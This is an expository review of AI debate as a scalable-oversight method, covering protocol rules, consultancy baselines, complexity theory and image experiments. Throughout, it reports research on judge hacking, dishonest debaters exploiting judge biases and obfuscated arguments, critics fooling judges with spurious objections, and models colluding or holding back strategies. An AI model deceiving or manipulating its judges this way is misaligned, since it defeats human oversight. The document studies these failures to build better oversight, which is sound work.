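# How debate format and channel constraints shape truth-finding in AI debate protocols

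## What a debate protocol is and how truth-finding is measured

AI debate is a method for checking AI systems' answers to questions that their human supervisors cannot settle unaided. Two models argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who decides which one wins. Developers can use the verdict to accept or reject an answer, or as the reward when they train the models. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. A debate protocol is the set of rules that determine the roles, the order of turns, the length and number of speeches, and what each party sees.

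### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way past a limit of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, and for others they can recognise a good result even if they cannot produce one. Some answers, however, have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism might be wrong, and so might the reply to it. The proposal therefore lets two systems answer each other until the dispute comes down to something the judge can settle.

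In the simplest version, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to win more often. Both agents can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go and chess programs have done. Users want the opening answer, so nobody needs to run the debate after training.

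"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's confidence does not decide when to stop, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport. The agents follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The hope is that one line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about all the lines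 they could have taken. The paper makes this idea exact for ideal players with a result from complexity theory.

Irving and colleagues let the agents choose what to argue for, and both may defend the same answer, so the rules don't force either one to lie. Many later experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, which makes scoring simple but forces one debater to lie in every debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead has a proposer write its own solution and a critic agree or disagree with it, and the judge decides whether the solution is right.

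### Why winning should favour the truth

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter in any given setting. With the steps around it written out, the argument has three premises:

- Persuasion: the judge gives the win to the debater who persuades.
- Refutation: against a skilled opponent, a false answer is harder to defend than a true one.
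- Training: the models move towards whatever wins.

If all three hold, training the models to win also trains them to give true answers.

The persuasion premise roughly describes what judges do, and on its own it favours neither debater. A judge who already believes something false may reward the debater who repeats it. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The argument for debate relies on refutation to prevent this, and refutation works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can follow the explanation. Using two copies of the same model at least keeps the opponents evenly matched.

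Training can go wrong even if honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that the models settle into honest play at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. But they also describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to catch lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

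In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a safety argument based on debate. Training must have come close to equilibrium, and at equilibrium the system must make few mistakes. The error rate must stay low during use, and the setting must tolerate the errors that remain. They also assume that human judgments are reliable enough on the questions people actually decide, that neither side can win with a flawed argument too hard for anyone to refute, and that the models do not hold back winning strategies during training. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case on this basis.

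Irving and colleagues raise the objection that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. They answer, in part, that other reward-trained systems can also learn to get reward by deception. They also considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but without a prior definition of honesty, the agents could collude on consistent lies. The defence against deception therefore has to come from the opponent, and the rules determine how much the opponent can do.

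### The rules that vary

| Rule | What differs between protocols | Premise it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence channel | The judge sees the full source, verified quotations, a few pixels, or only the debaters' own words | Refutation: the evidence against a lie has to reach the judge |
| Speech length | A limit in words or characters, or no limit | Persuasion, if judges favour longer speeches; refutation, if a short limit leaves no room to explain a flaw |
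| Number of rounds | Opening statements or a first critique only, or rebuttal rounds after them | Refutation: without another round a false objection stands |
| Turn order | Simultaneous turns, in which neither debater sees the other's speech of the same round, or sequential turns, in which the second speaker does | Refutation: nobody can answer the last speaker, who may gain a last-mover advantage |
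| The judge's part | The judge only reads, or also asks questions, ends the debate or confers with other judges | Persuasion: questions may expose a weak argument or reveal what the judge wants to hear |
| Live or delayed exchange | The parties answer at once or after a delay, in text or by voice | Persuasion: pauses and manner may sway the judge apart from the argument |

Each rule also affects training because it changes which strategies win. For example, simultaneous turns remove the asymmetry between the first and second speaker, but Irving and colleagues warn that such turns may make the game noisier or harder to learn.

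Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had to settle all six when they ran debates between people about short stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, a set-up known as information asymmetry. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 of software-verified quotations, so the debaters could reveal up to about 1.8% of an average story per round. They wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. The judge commented, gave a probability for each answer and decided when to stop, losing a small part of their score for every extra round. Participants could log in at any time, though the researchers set aside hours for near-live sessions. The judge saw the debaters' latest speeches only after both had arrived, because liars often took longer and the delay could have given them away.

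*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used stories that the judge could not read. But its model debaters spoke simultaneously in all three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech, and the judge could speak only in a separate interactive version. Because two "debate" experiments can differ in most of their rules, comparing their results directly is risky.

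### Consultancy and other comparisons

The verdict of a debate is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single expert argues unopposed for one answer, which is right half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge received as much argument and evidence per round as in a debate. Consultancy represents a bad case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is.

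Critics are right that this baseline is easy to beat, because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also tested open consultancy, an existing variant in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, to see whether training on a weak judge's verdicts would reinforce mistakes the model already makes. The judge was equally likely to accept the consultant's chosen answer whether it was right or wrong.

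*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's case. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy should come from refutation, not just from the judge hearing both sides. In the paper's experiment, double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so refutation accounted for less than half of it.

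The simplest comparison is with the judge's own answer without help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people for an answer before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy produced no such gain. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start from a false general belief, which helps explain why accuracy after debate was not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

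### The measures

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's solutions that are correct, whatever the judge decides. Proposer accuracy can be measured only where a model produces its own answer. It matters most for training because users will mainly see the answer, not the debate.

Win rate is the share of debates that a debater wins. Nobody needs an answer key to calculate it, so developers can train on it, but it measures persuasiveness and not truth. Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap sides, because some answers are easier to defend, and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the scale that chess uses. For two debaters with ratings E₁ and E₂, the first one's chance of winning is:

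P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Khan and colleagues also rated each model separately when it argued for the right answer and for the wrong one. With equal ratings, each side has a 50% chance of winning. If the honest side has a 200-point edge, the formula gives it a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. In their tournament, the honest side's edge grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall, which the refutation premise predicts. With consultancy, judge accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

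Accuracy can mislead when most solutions are right. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 75%, from 70 correct acceptances and 5 correct rejections. A judge who accepted every solution without reading it would also score 75%.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead, which takes in all four kinds of verdict:

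MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts correct solutions the judge accepts, TN wrong ones it rejects, FP wrong ones it accepts, and FN correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. In the example, the numerator is 70 × 5 − 20 × 5 = 250 and the denominator is about 1,299, so the correlation is about 0.19.

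Elasky and colleagues avoid the same problem by using macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two. The judge in the example would score about 0.85 on right solutions but 0.29 on wrong ones, because it caught only 5 of the 25 wrong solutions. The researchers consider accepting a wrong solution the worse error in training, because it teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

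### Fixed models and trained models

Most experiments on debate are inference-only, meaning that researchers run debates with existing models and never train them on the verdicts. These experiments can show whether a transcript helps a judge, but not what the models would learn to do if they were rewarded for winning. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the theoretical guarantees cover only debaters that have finished training.

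Best-of-N sampling is a low-compute substitute for training. A model produces N outputs and the experimenter keeps the one the judge scores highest. In a pool of 50 answers, one random draw finds the judge's favourite 2% of the time, while ten draws with replacement find it about 18% of the time. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied this method to both the critic and the proposer in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Selection favours the critiques that hurt a solution most and the solutions that survive them.

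The group also ran the proposer against the judge without a critic. On programming problems, the win rate rose while proposer accuracy fell, a clear case of judge hacking, but on a set of visual puzzles the same setup raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The method can only choose among outputs that the untrained model already produces, and it cannot show a trick spreading from one question to the next.

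Fewer studies train models through debate. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model on debates against itself, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model on mathematics problems while its weaker judge stayed fixed. Without a critic, the proposer's reward climbed while its accuracy and the judge's MCC declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and proposer accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Proposer accuracy can also improve while the judge is being misled. In a parallel experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, the proposer became more accurate even though the critic had learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

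### Judged debate and group discussion

AI researchers also use the word "debate" for multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a shared task, revise their answers and usually vote on a final answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of this kind. Some of the designs include a judge, but the aim is to get a better answer from the group, not to let a weaker party supervise strong models.

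Much of the accuracy gain from group debate may come from the vote. A mathematical analysis in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) implies that when critiques carry no useful signal, discussion does not on average make the agents more correct, and any gain comes from the vote alone. Experiments in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) also suggest this. On a hard multiple-choice test, group debate among small models beat a single answer by 5.2 percentage points, but sampling one model repeatedly and taking its most common answer beat debate by 2.0 points on average. Gains from pooling answers are not evidence that a weak judge can tell a true answer from a persuasive one.

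## How many turns and how much reading a judge needs in theory

A judge sees only one of the lines of argument the debaters could have taken. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, gives conditions under which one line is enough. The basic theory assumes that the judge is an algorithm that never errs on a small enough question, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

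### Why opposed turns add power

The judge must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, so a judge working alone can answer any question in P.

In the next case, a proposer makes one statement and nobody opposes it. The question might be whether a route through 50 towns can be shorter than 2,000 kilometres. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a route in every case, but a judge who is given one only has to add up the distances. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. A "no" is harder to prove because the proposer has no route to show.

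A critic can help with that. Ask instead whether the shortest route is exactly 1,950 kilometres long. The proposer states a route of that length, and the critic wins by stating a shorter one. If a perfect critic cannot do so, the claim is true. As a formula, the debate asks whether

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, whether there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge H accepts the answer to question q. A third turn adds another "there is". In chess, White can force mate in two if there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, there is a White move that gives mate. Complexity theorists call the resulting ladder of classes the polynomial hierarchy. Most of them believe that each layer contains questions the one below lacks, but nobody has proved even that NP is larger than P.

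A debate with a fixed number of turns stays within one layer of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Such debates can't settle questions outside PSPACE, because an algorithm could work through every possible debate one at a time, reusing the same memory.

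The proof works by repeated halving. A machine whose complete state takes m bits to write down has at most 2^m states, so if it ever stops, it stops within 2^m steps. The proposer claims that the machine ends at "yes" and gives the machine's complete state halfway through the run. If the claim is false, either the machine never gets from the start to that midpoint, or it never gets from there to "yes". The critic picks a false half, the proposer gives the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After m halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With m = 1,000, the run could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet the debate needs only 1,000 halvings and about a million bits of stated midpoints. An honest proposer can defend whichever half the critic picks, because every midpoint it gives is correct.

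A theorem from 1992 shows that a lone proposer can also reach PSPACE if the judge may ask it random questions, but the proof needs a full mathematical description of the computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the proof fails when the computation consults a black box, meaning a source of answers, such as human judgment, whose workings nobody can inspect. The debate theorem still holds with a black box, which is the main theoretical reason for adding a critic. Chen and colleagues also prove that a judge can do without the critic in some cases, for instance when a small share of wrong answers from the black box would not change the conclusion. The judge can then make spot checks. The authors see doing without the critic as an advantage because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful.

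### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate halving with counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose the proposer claims 173. It must then give separate counts for 1 to 512, which contains 97 primes, and 513 to 1,024, which contains 75. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. If the proposer gives 97 and 76, the critic picks the upper half and the proposer has to split the 76. The table shows one way the debate could go.

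| Halving | Range the critic picks | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 769–1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 897–1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 961–1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 993–1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 993–1,008 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,001–1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,001–1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,001–1,002 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer now has to maintain that 1,001 is prime. The judge finds that it equals 7 × 11 × 13, and the critic wins.

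The judge has read 31 short items (the opening count, two counts at each halving and the critic's ten choices), checked ten additions and tested one number. Without the debate, it would have had to test all 1,024 numbers to be sure the count was right. The gap widens quickly as the list grows. To count the primes among the roughly 10^30 numbers up to 2^100, the debate takes 100 halvings and the judge reads 301 items.

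The debaters still need correct counts for one range after another, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or roughly 10^15 steps when n is 100.

### Reading a few bits of a long transcript

In the prime debate, the judge reads everything the debaters write. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a transcript a judge could skip. They define the Debate Query Complexity (DQC) of a yes-or-no function f as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, for the debater who is right to be able to force a win. The judge may choose each bit based on the bits already read. DQC does not count the length of the transcript or the debaters' effort.

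Take a function that a circuit of a million logic gates can compute, where each gate combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the value of every gate. The critic then names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits. The judge reads those and looks up three more: the value that the proposer wrote for the gate and the values of its two inputs. If the proposer wrote 1 for an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, the critic wins. The judge has read 23 bits. For a circuit of s gates the bound is

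DQC(f) ≤ log(s) + 3

with the logarithm to base 2. The paper calls the technique cross-examination.

The judge can read so little because a wrong result must contain a local error. If the final output is wrong, some gate must be the first, counting forward from the input, to have a wrong value. That gate's inputs are right, so its value contradicts them. Where a gate draws on the question itself, the judge looks up the real input instead of relying on the proposer's claim. The judge doesn't check the other 999,997 values, and its only evidence about them is that a critic who wanted to win chose to attack something else.

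This debate effectively has two turns, a very long statement and a short objection. The debaters could instead work through the circuit from output to input, taking turns to choose the next gate. The judge would then read one bit per layer, plus the input bit at the end. For a circuit with 1,000 layers and a million gates, that is 1,001 bits instead of 23. A single objection can therefore replace a thousand short turns if the proposer can write out the whole computation.

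For the hardest questions in PSPACE no one could write it out, because it may run for 2^1,000 steps. The debaters then hold an ordinary debate first. Afterwards the proposer writes out how the judge would reach a verdict on that debate, gate by gate, and the critic points to one mistake in this record. If the judge's procedure takes m gates, the judge reads log(m) + 3 bits. A polynomial-time procedure has a polynomial number of gates, which makes log(m) at most a constant multiple of log n, written O(log n). The main theorem is an exact equivalence:

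PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

"/poly" means that the judge also receives advice of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length but not on its content. The advice is needed for the converse. A judge that makes a·log n look-ups has fewer than n^a places where it could ever look, so a polynomial-size table can describe everything it might do. That table serves as the advice, and the debaters can drop any round the judge would never look at.

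The judge cannot manage with many fewer look-ups, because it needs at least log n when the answer depends on all n input bits. Each look-up has two possible results, which can determine where the judge looks next, so ℓ look-ups allow for at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places across all possible results. Every input bit must be among those places, or flipping a missing one could change the right answer without changing the verdict. For example, deciding whether a million-bit string contains an odd number of ones takes at least 20 look-ups, since 19 would cover only 524,287 places. Choosing the look-ups at random barely helps, because a judge who may err a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3.

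The O(log n) bound on a judge's queries for an n-bit input allows a multiple of log n. If the judging procedure takes n³ gates, for example, the bound for a million-bit input is about 63 bits, which is still very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of this size takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is too low as a general rule.

The implications for human judges are less clear. Nobody can write out a person's judgment as a circuit, and a single step of an argument in English may not make sense without definitions from elsewhere. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements from a hundred-statement debate. In theory this limit doesn't make the judge less accurate, but they suspect that people working this way would make more mistakes. A language model can easily read a long transcript, so it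 has less need to skip parts. The 2026 paper leaves open whether debates between real models show logarithmic scaling, and whether the result holds when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters cannot use.

An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), treats human judgment as a black box from the start. In the version for consistent judges, the proposer writes out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time, and the critic points to one step. People judge only that step, so the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. For example, a rater could help train a model to write contracts by reading a fixed number of sentences from each. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and it wins even against an opponent with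 unlimited computing power. But the proposer must put everything in a form that people could check, which excludes the astronomically long computations that the PSPACE result covers.

### When the critic cannot find the flaw

The critic in the prime debate always knew which half was false, but a critic who couldn't count primes would have to guess. If only one half is false at each split, ten guesses lead to the false number with a probability of 1 in 1,024, no better than testing one number at random.

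According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the main limitation of the 2018 theorem is that finding the false part of a claim may take far more computation than splitting the claim did. This doesn't matter for debaters with unlimited computation, but real models have limits. A dishonest proposer can even split a claim so that neither side can tell which part is false, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to perfect play would still be honest and only miss some arguments, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

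A human judge who reads only the disputed step has no protection against a weak critic. If the critic objects to a sound step and overlooks a false one, the judge checks the sound step and correctly finds nothing wrong with it. A language model that reads the entire transcript might notice the false step by itself, but the theorems do not guarantee this, and a judge that could do it reliably would hardly need the critic.

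### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

Suppose the judge in the prime debate believes that 1,001 is prime. The proposer can then claim 173 primes and put the extra one in whichever range contains 1,001, all ten times. The judge does every addition correctly and still gives the proposer the win. Being wrong about one number out of 1,024 is enough, because the proposer decides where to place the error. Narrowing a dispute saves reading but makes the verdict depend on a single judgment, which a dishonest debater can help select.

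The 2023 protocol has a version for judges who err at random. In its example, the proposer reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaves out one study, and states that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The protocol works only if small shifts in such probabilities cannot change the final answer much. The number of judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, but with the sensitivity parameter set to 1, the published constants still require on the order of ten million judgments of the disputed step.

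Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people reliably get certain questions wrong. Repeating the judgment does not correct such errors. If eleven judges each err independently on 30% of questions, their majority is wrong on about 8%, but it is wrong on 30% if the same questions mislead all of them. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes human biases as highly correlated across judges and over time, and lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem for debate.

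Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far style alone can move a verdict. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in short detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, using fallacies, jargon, extra length or an early framing of the case. That side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The sample was too small to establish the effect of any one technique.

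The result shows what deliberate manipulation can do, but not how often it would occur, because the researchers told the models to use these techniques and kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language-model judges and moved none in the opposite direction. The opponents' speeches were also unchanged from the original debates, so opponents could not point out the tricks. Trained debaters might be better at pointing them out, but they might also find better tricks.

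Replacing the human judge with a language model does not solve the problem. Developers may train a model to predict human verdicts because human time is expensive, but the model can learn people's biases and add errors of its own. Every copy makes much the same errors, and debaters have many chances to find them during training. A model judge may also fail to benefit from a debate that helps people, as Carro and colleagues found with weaker models.

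### When claims do not split cleanly

If a claimed total of primes is wrong, at least one of the smaller counts that add up to it must be wrong too. Some practical disputes work in nearly the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by checking the version number.

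Other questions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, though they were unsure whether this works in general. It does work when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition. Simulations with random events are also difficult, because a dishonest proposer can choose events that are each plausible but together almost impossible, which leaves the critic no single false step to point to.

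Li and colleagues show that when the critic cannot tell which parts of a claim are false, the difficulty of exposing a false claim depends heavily on how it splits into parts. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random exposes the lie about one time in four. If the proposer says that only 50 do, being wrong about a single paper would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. In the extreme case, a claim requires all 99 parts to be true, so one error makes it false.

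They measure this fragility with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. A critic who samples the parts with the right weights has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. ρ is 4 for the majority claim with two-thirds support and 99 for a claim that needs all 99 parts. If the debaters split the claim d times before a person judges the last part, the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. Three levels of 99 parts each produce 970,299 statements at the bottom. At ρ = 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 300 repetitions would catch one with 99% probability. At ρ = 99, the critic has no advantage over checking every statement.

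Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If human judgment is a black box, any protocol for claims that split in this way needs at least about ρ^d queries to it. This is consistent with the small number of judgments in the 2023 protocol, because the bound covers queries by both the critic and the judge, while the 2023 count includes only the judge's and leaves the rest of the work to the critic.

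In their protocol, the critic can object that an argument is too fragile, and if it is, the proposer loses even when its claim is true. They consider this a natural restriction for human judges, since an argument made of many rough judgments should not collapse when one is slightly off. However, AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one fragile point, such as the initial interpretation of the question, where a mistake ruins everything that follows, so the restriction would exclude a lot. Buhl and colleagues note that a related protocol returns no answer in such cases, so fragility does not by itself produce false answers. But a developer would get little use from such a protocol if a large share of the relevant questions were fragile.

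## What evidence reaches the judge: pixels, quotations and hidden texts

In the theoretical model of debate, the judge can look up the real input when the debaters dispute a claim about it. In experiments with information asymmetry, the judge cannot, and learns about a picture or a story only from what the debaters pass on. The protocol's evidence channel determines what can reach the judge from the source, how much of it, and whether anything guarantees that it is genuine.

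A guarantee that the evidence is genuine matters at least as much as the amount of evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays covered. One debater says heads, the other says tails, and a longer debate only repeats the disagreement.

Debate can help a judge by delivering facts or by checking them. Suppose the question is whether a lease allows a dog. A judge who has never seen the lease needs someone to quote the clause on pets, which is delivery. A judge who has the whole lease may still have missed that a later clause overrides it, and pointing this out is checking. Checking matters most for scalable oversight, because people supervising a very capable model may have all the relevant material and still not know what follows from it. Experiments that hide the source from the judge measure the two benefits together.

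### Revealing single pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two agents saw the image, but the judge did not. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They stated their digits at the start and then took turns revealing one pixel each, until the judge had 4 or 6. They could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest agent could choose misleading ones. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from random bright pixels, and it picked whichever of the two digits it found more likely. The agents needed no training. Before each move they simulated 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge.

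| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any of them succeeded. This offset the judge's easier choice, which was between two digits with debate and among ten without it. The honest agent's advantage was that it could choose its pixels to answer one particular lie. To show that a 7 is not a 1, for example, it could reveal a pixel at the far end of the top stroke. That advantage shrank when the liar did not have to state a digit and won with any wrong guess by the judge, as the last column shows.

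Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the channel, which carried only bright pixels. An honest agent could have refuted the claim that a 5 was an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules did not allow it.

Irving and colleagues also built a website for people to play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel per debate. If Alice says a certain point is the cat's green eye and Bob knows the point is brown, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right about the colour. He might reply that the green is a blade of grass, and she can answer that grass would continue above and below the eye. A tiny amount of verified evidence can therefore support a long debate, provided the debaters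 can use it at the exact point of dispute. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

The MNIST test showed that pixels chosen by two opponents helped the judge more than random pixels. It had no consultancy condition, so a single agent choosing all the pixels might have helped just as much.

### Four cells and perfect play

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a redesign that adds this comparison. The redesign uses images of digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals. Each comes in an original version and a "whitened" one, from which the experimenters removed the simplest statistical differences between classes. A grid divides each image into 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them.

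The proposer names a class, such as "7" or "sandal", and reveals cells to support it. The critic, which also sees the whole image, reveals cells that lower the judge's confidence in that class. In the two-turn version, the proposer reveals two cells and then the critic reveals two. In the four-turn version, they alternate, one cell at a time. In consultancy, the proposer chooses all four cells.

Both players use exact minimax, which means that each chooses its best move on the assumption that the other will do the same. With two turns, the value of naming class c is

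V(c) = max over a, min over b, of J(c | a, b)

where a is the proposer's pair of cells, b is the critic's pair, and J is the judge's confidence in c after seeing all four. The proposer names the class with the highest V. There are 630 possible pairs for the proposer and 561 for the critic, so a computer can work through all 353,430 combinations for each image. Because the players make no mistakes, a bad result must come from the judge or the rules.

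In the first set of experiments, the judge learned to classify images from random cells and was not trained further. The table shows proposer accuracy, the share of images for which the proposer named the true class. In the "random evidence" column, nobody selects cells, and the proposer names the class that the judge would favour on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

| Images | Random evidence | Consultancy | Debate, four turns | Classifier that sees the whole image |
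|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Objects and animals | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Objects and animals, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Consultancy shows judge hacking in a pure form. A few of the 58,905 sets of cells make the judge confident of something false, and a perfect consultant finds them. The experimenters also weakened the players by making them choose at random from their best few options. As the consultant became stronger, accuracy fell on all six kinds of image, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points.

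Debate largely prevented this. A false class has to remain convincing whatever cells the critic adds, so a rare combination that makes a 4 look like a 9 does not help the proposer if one more cell spoils it. But debate did little beyond discouraging such combinations. With perfect players, it ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above random evidence, and even at the best playing strength it led by at most 2.9 points.

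The channel could carry enough information for a much better result. When the experimenters searched for the four cells that best supported the whole-image classifier's answer, the frozen judge came within 2.3 points of that classifier's accuracy on all six kinds of image. One reason for debate's small lead is that random cells are already informative in these images, so the true class usually comes out ahead on average. The post notes that this would not hold for a book, where a few random lines would rarely answer a specific question. Another reason is that the frozen judge treated the cells as if they had been picked at random. In the theory, a critic's failure to find a better objection is evidence for the claim, but this judge could not use that evidence.

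### Judges that learn how the evidence was chosen

The experimenters therefore trained new judges on the plays that each protocol produced, using the true classes as feedback. These judges could learn that a proposer or critic had picked the cells on purpose. Some saw only the cells and others also saw the proposer's claim. Each debate judge had a matching control judge that saw the selected cells in shuffled order, which hid who had revealed each cell. The table gives judge accuracy on the original digits.

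| Protocol | Judge sees only the cells | Judge also sees the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| Debate, two turns | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| Two turns, shuffled control | 87.0% | 94.1% |
| Debate, four turns | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Four turns, shuffled control | 73.7% | 87.9% |

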